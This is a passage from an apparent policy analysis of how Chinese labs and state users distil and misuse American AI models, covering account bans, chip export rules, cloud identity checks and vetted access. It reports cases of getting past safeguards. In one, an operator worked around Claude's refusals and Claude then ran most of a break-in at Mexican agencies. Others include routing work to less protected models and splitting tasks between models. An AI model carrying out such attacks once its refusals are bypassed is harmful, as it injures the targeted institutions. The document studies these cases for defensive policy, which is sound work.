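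KYC doesn't stop users from misusing legitimate accounts. LKM Company, the French advertising agency behind about 70 fake news sites, is a real business in a country that Anthropic serves. It could have passed every check described here, because a registration number doesn't show what a customer plans to write.

Professional intelligence services are probably the hardest to stop. They were giving their officers false names, genuine-looking passports and companies with real offices long before AI models were sold. Opening an account through one of those companies would take fairly little extra work.

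## Copying a model through its outputs

When a provider closes an account, the user keeps every answer the model already gave. A police officer is left with some old reports, but an AI company can train its own model on the answers. If the company publishes that model, the officer can download it and use it without risking another ban.

In this way, distillation can turn access that a provider can withdraw into a model that nobody can take back.

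### How distillation works

The stronger model is called the teacher, and the model in training is called the student. A developer collects prompts that require the skill it wants the student to learn, such as a few thousand programming problems, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers. It then removes the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.

Next, the developer trains the student to reproduce the answers. The student reads a prompt and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's actual token more likely, which means reducing this sum over all the tokens in the answer:

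*loss = −Σ ln P(teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far)*

If the student gives the teacher's token a probability of 10%, that token adds 2.3 to the loss, compared with only 0.1 at a probability of 90%. With enough examples, the student also answers new problems of the same kind more like the teacher.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents. In one small example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had a second OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because the answer to one expensive query can be reused.

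The teacher can also grade the student's answers or write exercises for it. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects.

Distilling a model requires only an account, while stealing its weights requires breaking into the provider's computers. Stolen weights give the thief an exact copy, but distillation produces an imitation, which may be good at programming and poor at tasks its developer never asked the original model about.

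Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is hard to distinguish from ordinary use. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Google sells tools for doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic object when somebody uses their models' answers to build a competitor, which their terms restrict. A single request for help with data analysis looks the same whether the sender wants the analysis or wants to train a model on the answer, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

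### The companies' accounts

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such copying in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and had bypassed its access restrictions through third-party services that hid the source of the requests (Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*).

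Google Threat Intelligence Group described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, apparently meant to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google's systems detected the campaign in real time. Google attributed the copying attempts it saw to private companies and researchers around the world, not to state hacking groups.

Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

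In September, Anthropic published much larger numbers and accused more companies.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
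| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given | – | – |

The daily averages assume that "May to July" means all 92 days. By that measure, DeepSeek sent requests more than three times as fast as Moonshot, although its total was smaller. DeepSeek generated about 80 times as many exchanges in its two weeks in July as Anthropic had reported in February. Some of that increase may reflect better detection.

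Not every exchange becomes a training example. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, used many of its requests to clean up answers it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for training models.

The account bans had limited effect. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another group. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, including conversations between Claude and users of proxy resellers. A buyer like this can train on Claude's answers without opening an account.

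### State users who got Claude by accident

Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek sold Claude's answers as their own. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic, mostly to Opus models, and showed the customers Claude's replies. It also saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training.

A probable military user uploaded surveillance footage of one person to find out whether that person was behaving abnormally. The footage came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities and institutes linked to a state-owned defence electronics group. Another customer was an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company. The engineer's requests contained working passwords or keys from several Chinese firms.

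DeepSeek forwarded requests from some customers who used its models inside other companies' coding tools. These customers included the IT worker with the Russian defence data and the engineers working for a Chinese police bureau, who had built a tool that compared people's movements with police records using their national ID numbers.

Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows that these customers received Claude's answers, and it competes with both companies. It does, however, distinguish these cases from that of Xiaomi, which it found had also sent its customers' conversations to Claude, but only to make training data and without passing the answers back to them.

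If Anthropic is right, the users had chosen Chinese models, so this shouldn't count as evidence for a capability gap, convenience or deniability. The cases do show that police contractors and at least one probable military user were content to rely on a Chinese commercial service.

The finding also means that Claude could have done some of the work that investigators credited to DeepSeek in the case of the hackers in Hong Kong, who ran a DeepSeek model inside Claude Code. DeepSeek selected customers with this kind of set-up when it forwarded requests to Claude. But nobody has shown that it forwarded any of the hackers' requests, and their logs are from June, while Anthropic's count is from July. Anyone who tests DeepSeek's models through the company's own service may also be getting some answers from Claude. Downloading the model files and running them avoids this problem.

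By cutting off the forwarding, Anthropic could have learned how large the capability gap was for the police engineers' work. The engineers would presumably have started getting answers from a real DeepSeek model, and if they didn't notice, the gap was small. No one has reported what happened.

### Replies from China

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused the same three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu, in a joint advisory. None of the six responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

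China's Ministry of Commerce responded that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext for action against Chinese companies. Chen and Li (2026), writing in the state-run Global Times, complain in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory offered no evidence. In an earlier statement, the ministry said it understood that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

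The complaint that outsiders can't check the evidence, including Anthropic's logs, is fair. But Chinese researchers have openly published papers about training on American models' answers, so there is little doubt that the practice exists. Its scale, the use of fake accounts and how much Chinese companies gained are disputed.

Critics also point out that American companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and now face lawsuits over it. Creating thousands of accounts under false names differs from copying public web pages in how a company gets the text, but that doesn't settle whether training on somebody else's work is theft.

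### How much copying explains

The American agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A rough calculation supports the second view, at least for basic training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens from Claude, the total would be about 300 billion tokens. That is less than 1% of the roughly 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train its Qwen3 models. Claude's answers could not have replaced the ordinary text from which a model learns language and facts, or the chips needed to process it.

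But a small amount of good material can greatly improve a model late in training, when it learns to reason through problems and use tools. The Shanghai researchers thought 10,750 examples were worth the effort. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, though it gives no figures.

The accusation against Moonshot shows how hard it is to measure what copying contributes to a model. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the Trump administration accused Moonshot in July of copying Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Fable 5 came out in early June and Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had about five weeks to collect answers and train on them. That might be enough to improve an existing model, but it seems far too short to account for most of what Kimi K3 can do. Moonshot could have copied older models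 for much longer, and federal agencies say it used 18 American models in all (CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*).

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is not among the companies Anthropic accused. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reports that ByteDance's founder barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. This suggests that people in the industry think copying saves time, but one company's expectation doesn't show how much time it saves.

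Copying had also not closed the gap when the US standards agency NIST tested DeepSeek V3.1, a model from August 2025. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks, although DeepSeek had been distilling American models since late 2024, according to the agencies.

### Skills without safeguards

A student model can learn a teacher model's skills without its safeguards. Some safeguards are filters that run outside the teacher, so they don't appear in its answers. The teacher's refusals do appear, but a developer who wants useful training examples will probably discard them.

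Anthropic says that its safeguards don't transfer to a copied model. It also says that distillation can help a model gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning improves performance on nearly everything. This is plausible, but Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion and doesn't describe the experiments.

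NIST found that agents running on one of DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The test doesn't show that distillation caused this vulnerability to hijacking, since DeepSeek may have spent less effort on security.

Zhipu provides the clearest link between copying and state hackers. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers prepared hacking exercises before releasing GLM 5.3 and collected solutions from another American lab's best model. They had first tried Fable, but its safeguards hindered them. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, later wrote the Firefox attacks, though nobody can say how much of that skill came from the other lab's model.

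### Labs and the Chinese state

Most of the published evidence concerns Chinese AI companies rather than the Chinese state. The American agencies wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which does not mean that Beijing ordered them. Reuters found that in its documents the government encourages distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for industry, but doesn't tell companies to copy American models.

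The forwarded requests are some evidence that the state did not closely direct the scheme. Chinese security officials are very unlikely to have approved a scheme that sent police work and footage from outside military sites to an American company. More likely, they didn't know about it.

China's military uses the companies' models. Just Security cites dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek. These contracts don't show that DeepSeek helped the military, because it publishes its models and a contractor can use them without its help. American officials, however, say that DeepSeek has willingly supported China's military and intelligence work. The United States had already restricted Zhipu's access to American technology in January 2025, saying that Zhipu was helping to modernise the military.

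Some military researchers have copied models themselves rather than relying on AI companies to do it. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers had used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train systems for defence work (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). Closing their accounts would stop them from collecting more answers, but they would keep the models they had already trained.

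### What Washington has done

So far, the US government has mostly issued warnings. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused mainly Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" copying, though he acknowledged that the copies don't fully match the originals' abilities (Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026)). The State Department then warned other governments about models distilled from American ones. In July, American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, who said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

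The September advisory urged providers to improve detection and share what they learn. It also suggested that they quietly give suspected copiers altered answers. Google already had defences that could make its answers less useful for training a student model.

Secretly altered answers could harm many honest customers. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of the copiers but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 4,500 copiers and 9,950 honest customers, who would get worse answers without knowing why. A provider that requires identity verification at least gives wrongly flagged customers a chance to correct the mistake.

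Just Security proposes tougher measures, starting with the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it. If the copying continued, the US government would impose financial sanctions on individuals and eventually on the companies. Just Security acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry needs. As of mid-October 2026, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

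Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told senators that some countermeasures could backfire by making American companies less competitive or drawing resources away from other threats. She preferred measures that also help against other kinds of misuse, such as sharing intelligence. That seems sensible here, because the same proxy networks serve both AI labs and state users. Taking one down could cut off both a lab that is copying a model and a police bureau that is using it.

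The providers' defences may have had some effect. Anthropic now shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning, which makes saved answers less useful for training. In November, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic were helping to delay Zhipu's next major model, GLM-5.5. The report also attributes the delay to new American limits on overseas computing power, so it is hard to tell how much the blocks on copying contributed. Such a delay makes a state user wait longer for a better model, but the user can keep using the old one.

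## Chip controls and rented computing power

The delay to Zhipu's next model also had to do with chips. A lab that copies Claude's answers still needs chips to train a model on those answers, and the US government has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022.

American chip controls make it harder to train frontier models and run large fleets of agents, but they do very little to stop someone from running one copy of a finished model. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together for months, and running thousands of agents at once can take hundreds or more. One copy of a finished model can run on a single server.

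### From one server to a fleet

A common rule of thumb for the work of training a model is

*operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens*

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3, training would have taken about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. NVIDIA's H200 chip can do just under 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one H200 would need about 1,800 years, and about 7,300 of them could finish in three months. Failed experiments and later training would need more computing power.

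Running the finished model takes eight B300 chips, as in the earlier cost example. Those chips have 2,304 GB of memory between them, and Kimi K3's files take up 1,561 GB. The rest holds the text each agent is working on. Suppose that takes 10 GB per agent (a guess, since it depends on how long the agents' notes get):

*agents per server = (2,304 − 1,561) ÷ 10 ≈ 74*

The chips have to read roughly everything in their memory to write one more token for every agent. Together they can read about 64,000 GB a second, so each full read takes 0.036 seconds and each agent gets about 28 tokens a second.

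A fleet of 10,000 agents would therefore need 136 servers, which would cost $68 million at $500,000 each and draw about 1.9 megawatts. Spread over four years, the fleet would cost about $19 million a year, including power but not staff. Buying the same output from Moonshot at $15 per million tokens would cost about $130 million a year if the agents ran continuously, so anyone who keeps such a fleet busy has a strong reason to own chips.

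No published case of state use clearly needed a fleet of that size. The Changsha group's scheduled intelligence work, for example, used thirteen agents, and one server could have run more than five times as many.

### Chip rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of sensitive technology, began the controls on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). Its first rules covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment.

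The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then spent several years closing gaps in the controls. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even one outside China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips depend on, and to more chipmaking equipment.

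In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere. The Trump administration never enforced it, and in January 2026 it relaxed the limits on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case decisions for some chips. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* names the H200 and AMD's MI325X, and lists a 25% tariff and a 50% volume cap among the conditions.

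Even the stricter chip controls left a large gap, because renting a chip did not count as an export. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS took this position in 2009 and confirmed it in 2014. A Chinese lab that couldn't buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia could rent time on the same chips if a Malaysian company owned them. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American agency was mapping these arrangements in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3 drew attention to them.

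### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if the sender knows that the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is in one of these places. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

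BIS attached the condition to the chips rather than declaring that renting is an export, so the licence requirement also applies when a data centre already has the chips and later starts to serve a Chinese company on a large scale. Centres that were doing this before the rule came out have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

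BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the department used a 2018 export law to put all these rules into force without asking for comments first.

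"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes:

*H200: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800*

*B300: 13,500 × 4 = 54,000*

The limit is therefore about 760 H200s or 222 B300s.

| Job | Chips | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
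| Run one copy of Kimi K3 | 8 B300s | 4% |
| Run 1,000 agents | 112 B300s | 50% |
| Run 10,000 agents | 1,088 B300s | 490% |
| Train a model like Kimi K3 in three months | 7,300 H200s | 960% |

By this estimate, a Chinese company could rent enough chips to run about 2,000 agents without triggering the rule. Training a model like Kimi K3 on the 760 H200s the limit allows would take almost two and a half years, by which time the model would be obsolete.

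The limit is also better suited to training than to agents. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share work and data as a single system. Training usually needs linked chips, while separate agents can run in separate data centres. BIS may have to change how it counts chips if it also wants to limit large fleets of agents. It is accepting comments on the rule until January 2027.

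Congress may go further. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl, a company that installs data centres. The act would let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips directly, instead of only through their sale. On 3 December, lawmakers were also considering stricter chip controls in the annual defence bill, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, 2026).

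### Identity checks for cloud customers

A data centre operator can comply with the November rule only if it knows who its customers are. Its problem differs from the one OpenAI and Anthropic face because a cloud company that rents out chips usually doesn't monitor what customers do with them, so it can't identify a police bureau from the questions it asks.

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the companies to verify and report only those customers who rent enough computing power to build a frontier model. They also argued that renting out computing power gives a government finer control than selling chips does. A seller can't take back a chip, but a cloud company can limit how much a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time.

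In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and record details such as payment methods and internet addresses. The companies and resellers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with hacking. Part of the aim was to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers.

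A state hacking group that rented one server to run an open-weight model would use far too little computing power to fall under Egan and Heim's scheme, but the 2024 proposal would have covered the rental. The group could still have evaded it by using a false identity or renting from a cloud company in another country.

The Biden administration left office without finishing that rule. Its AI Diffusion Rule took a narrower approach, under which cloud companies were supposed to ask some customers whether they meant to export the models they trained (Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025)).

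The current checks on remote users are conditions on chip exports. Under the January 2026 policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects a Chinese buyer to screen its remote users and keep out prohibited ones, such as military users. The exporter also has to list remote users in eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran. A Chinese cloud company seems to have little reason to report its own country's security services, and BIS would probably struggle to find out if it didn't.

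The November rule makes data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories responsible for checking who directly or indirectly owns their customers. These companies have more reason to be careful, because BIS can cut off their future supply. But the duty concerns large customers, so it poses little risk to a contractor who rents eight chips for a week.

### Why chip rules miss API users

A state hacker in Shanghai or Tehran who uses Claude through an API sends text to Anthropic and gets text back. The chips stay in a data centre, and the hacker doesn't buy, import or rent them. Export rules on chips therefore don't directly affect this kind of use.

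The November rule covers "indirect" access to computing power, but on the figures above, thirteen agents would use about 18% of a Kimi K3 server, which is well under 1% of the rule's limit. A provider would reach the limit only by serving a Chinese company on a very large scale.

BIS nevertheless lists cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development among its reasons for the rule. State users have done all three with American services, and APT28's malware used a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. The rule may prevent future operations that need large numbers of chips, but it would have done little to stop the operations reported so far.

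An API is, in effect, also a way to use American chips. When Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests to Claude, the requests ran on Anthropic's chips instead of Moonshot's. Anthropic doesn't say that Moonshot did this to save computing power, but a lab short of chips would have had that reason too. Copying is also more attractive to such a lab, since a good answer from Claude can replace some trial and error that would use a lot of computing power.

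### How chip limits affect the demand for APIs

If chip limits slow Chinese labs, the models that state users can run themselves fall further behind American ones. American services then become more attractive to users who need the best model, and more of them may put up with resellers and account bans.

The best evidence for this comes from Moonshot. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas chips entirely. Suppose each new model starts out 64 days behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, and then falls further behind by a day every day:

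*average lag = 64 days + half the time between releases*

Moonshot's models lag closed models by an average of about five months if it releases one every six months, and about eight months if it releases one a year. If the task length that closed models can manage doubles every 5.5 months, as Mozilla found, the slower release schedule would increase their advantage over Moonshot's models from about 1.9 times to 2.8 times.

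That would be a substantial difference for long engineering projects, though not for routine office work. The estimate covers only one lab, and users can switch to whichever Chinese model is newest. Other Chinese labs that rent chips abroad face the same rule, however, so switching would help less than before. The sources describe what Moonshot expects, not what has happened. The rule is only a few weeks old, and existing overseas data centres still have until February.

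Chip limits make API bans more valuable, because a banned user has a worse model to go back to. This also gives the user more reason to evade the ban, which makes it harder to enforce.

### How API bans affect the demand for chips

Users who lose access to an American service need somewhere else to run their work, but state offices that move would add little to the demand for chips. The briefing office in the earlier cost example produces 60,000 tokens a day. A thousand such offices would produce 60 million, or about 2,100 a second over an eight-hour day, which is roughly what one Kimi K3 server can generate.

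Agents need more computing power, but the larger effect probably comes from ordinary customers. When OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would block traffic from China, companies including Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu offered free tokens or other help to developers who switched, Reuters reported. Paying customers give Chinese labs money and a reason to buy more chips, and the police can also use the better models these labs build.

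This is an argument against broad regional bans, though not a decisive one. The Chinese government wants a strong domestic AI industry whatever American companies do, and Chinese labs would compete for those customers anyway.

### Smuggled and Chinese chips

Chip limits can widen the gap only if they leave Chinese labs short of chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted NVIDIA chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 14 kilowatts per server, that power could run about 107,000 eight-chip servers, or almost 800 fleets of 10,000 agents. The real number would be lower, since many of the chips are older and cooling takes some of the power. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with his company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen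 Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that Chinese-owned companies abroad need licences, but said that legitimate data centres could for now keep running the chips they already had.

China also makes its own chips. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A few months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. The 910C is somewhat slower than an H200. Even 200,000 chips would be plenty for every police bureau and spy agency in these cases, but Chinese labs could use many times more for training.

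Epoch AI's figures suggest that the controls will matter more for fleets over time. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) estimates how much agent work all the AI chips sold so far could do. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips are much better at this work. If a country's capacity had stayed flat that year, its share of the world total would have fallen by almost four fifths. China's capacity did grow, but it has the most trouble getting the newest chips. Epoch AI expects the growth to slow.

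A falling share of computing power matters most if states compete on how many AI agents they can run, for example to find software flaws faster than the other side can fix them. It matters much less to an intelligence service that needs 500 agents and already has the servers for them.

Chips are scarce in China, so someone also has to decide who gets them. A national intelligence service can probably get priority, even if that means taking chips from a lab. Municipal police bureaus and small contractors can't count on that, and they are the kind of users American providers repeatedly find in their logs.

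## What API restrictions change at the margin

A municipal police bureau that loses its Claude account can still run Qwen on its own machines or pay Moonshot for Kimi. The bureau loses only the advantage Claude has over the next best model it can use.

Reports of AI misuse usually make a different comparison, between the harm a user did with AI and the harm they would have done without it. Anthropic, for example, defines uplift this way. This is a sensible way to judge how dangerous AI is, but it overstates what a ban achieves, because few state users now have to do without AI altogether.

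### The value of a restriction

A better measure is

*value = share of use denied × (uplift from the denied model − uplift from the best substitute) − costs*

Uplift means how much more the user achieves with a model than without one. The share of use denied is the fraction of the user's work with the model that the restriction still stops after the user has tried new accounts, resellers and different wording. Costs include the honest customers a provider turns away and the intelligence about a user's activity that it loses when the user leaves.

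Suppose a hacking team manages 40 intrusions a month with the frontier model, 30 with the best open-weight model and 10 with neither. The frontier model's uplift is then 30 intrusions and the substitute's is 20. A restriction that denies the team half of its use of the frontier model prevents

*0.5 × (30 − 20) = 5 intrusions a month*

Even a perfect ban would prevent only ten intrusions a month, because the team can fall back on the open-weight model. Assuming that the team does this half of its work without any model gives an estimate of 0.5 × 30 = 15 prevented intrusions a month, which is three times the correct figure.

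| Situation | Intrusions a month with the substitute | Share of use denied | Intrusions prevented a month | Naive count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 30 | 50% | 5 | 15 |
| Substitute nearly as good | 38 | 50% | 1 | 15 |
| Poor substitute | 15 | 50% | 12.5 | 15 |
| Team quickly replaces banned accounts | 30 | 5% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Provider serves only vetted users | 30 | 95% | 9.5 | 28.5 |

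A restriction's harm to defenders can outweigh its benefit. Suppose it keeps some defenders from using the model, and they would have stopped two intrusions a month with it. In the starting example, the net benefit falls from five prevented intrusions a month to three. If the attackers' substitute is nearly as good as the frontier model, the restriction does more harm than good.

The benefit also shrinks as open-weight models improve. If the gap closes evenly over T months, then

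*total prevented = share denied × starting gap × T ÷ 2*

If the restriction denies half the use and the gap starts at ten intrusions, it prevents 15 intrusions in total when the substitute takes six months to catch up, and 30 when it takes a year. The naive count for a year would be 180. But the gap reopens whenever an American company releases a stronger model that the team could have used. If the gap stayed at ten all year, the restriction would prevent 60 intrusions.

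Nobody has these numbers for a real state user, but the published cases give a rough idea of how users respond when a provider restricts their access.

### Moving to a weaker model

Safeguards can make a model less useful without blocking anyone's access. If they reduced the number of intrusions the team in the example could carry out with the frontier model from 40 to 28, the team would switch to the open-weight model and carry out 30. Users will therefore probably leave a model once its safeguards make it less useful than the next best one.

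Zhipu seems to have reached that point when it gave up on Claude Fable and used less protected models. The safeguards probably limited Zhipu less than this suggests. According to Anthropic, Zhipu got the solutions to its hacking exercises from another American company's best model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them, so it may have lost very little by giving up Fable. Fable's safeguards would have achieved more if the other company's had been as strong.

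Anthropic's safeguards seem to have done more against the influenza researcher who got past its regional ban. Its filters kept the researcher from using its best models for the riskiest work, which left Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave much less help than its more capable ones would have. But it can't see whether the researcher also used another company's model.

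Some criminals avoid API restrictions by splitting a job between models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes EvilTokens, a phishing service for hire that used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini only to translate stolen emails, a task that looks harmless. It used open-weight Llama models from 2024 for the riskier task of writing fraudulent emails. OpenAI's monitoring may have pushed that work onto older models, but they were evidently good enough for a service that people would pay for.

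The share of harmful use that safeguards stop is hard to estimate. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on the 50 hacking tasks in CyScenarioBench, and its ordinary safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Without safeguards, the model completed 34. The 100% denial rate may not hold against real attackers, who try to disguise what they are doing and try again after a refusal.

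Persistence can get an attacker past a model's refusals. Check Point Research reports that one operator, apparently a criminal after money, broke into nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. Claude refused at first, but the operator found a way around the refusals that also worked in later sessions. Claude then ran most of the attack, in which 1,088 prompts led to 5,317 commands. Opus 5.5 came out months later, and its safeguards may well be better, but the Mexican case is a reason not to take the 100% figure literally.

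### Coming back after a ban

A ban denies use only until the user finds another way in. The virologists' platform was back within days, and Alibaba had a second pool of accounts to move to. One person in rural Bangladesh who produced fake news for an opposition party's supporters rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic expects the people behind that operation to try again, so it has built tools to recognise their habits. These tools are probably more useful than the ban, because they help Anthropic close each later account sooner.

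Stolen keys make returning even easier. Check Point Research describes Bissa Scanner, a hacking platform used in more than 900 confirmed break-ins. Its operators searched victims' files for keys to Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and other AI services. A group with a stock of keys can replace a cancelled one immediately.

The known cases may make bans look weaker than they are, because a provider is more likely to notice banned users who come back than those who give up. For most of the users it banned, Anthropic doesn't mention whether they returned.

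### Vetted access

Anthropic took a stricter approach with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. In April 2026 it gave the model to partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software, with up to $100 million in free use. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

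OpenAI has a similar trusted-access programme. According to the security site Anti-Abuse, OpenAI gives defenders a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak for specialised security work.

Vetted access seems to prevent a much larger share of hostile use than account bans do. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, although Chinese labs copied its public models on a huge scale. The Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model failed. Neither fact rules out undetected access, for example by a spy at a partner company, and the risk grows as more organisations join.

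In October, Anthropic replaced this single group with three levels of access. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking suspected flaws, and individuals, including independent researchers, can apply for it. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems. Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of verified organisations that test safety systems.

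The Hacker News reports that on the same 50 CyScenarioBench tasks, the safeguards for Defense Access still blocked 46, while those for Red Team Access blocked none. With Red Team Access, Opus 5.5 completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards. A state hacker who talked their way into Red Team Access would therefore get nearly all the help the model can give with an attack, but Defense Access would give them fairly little.

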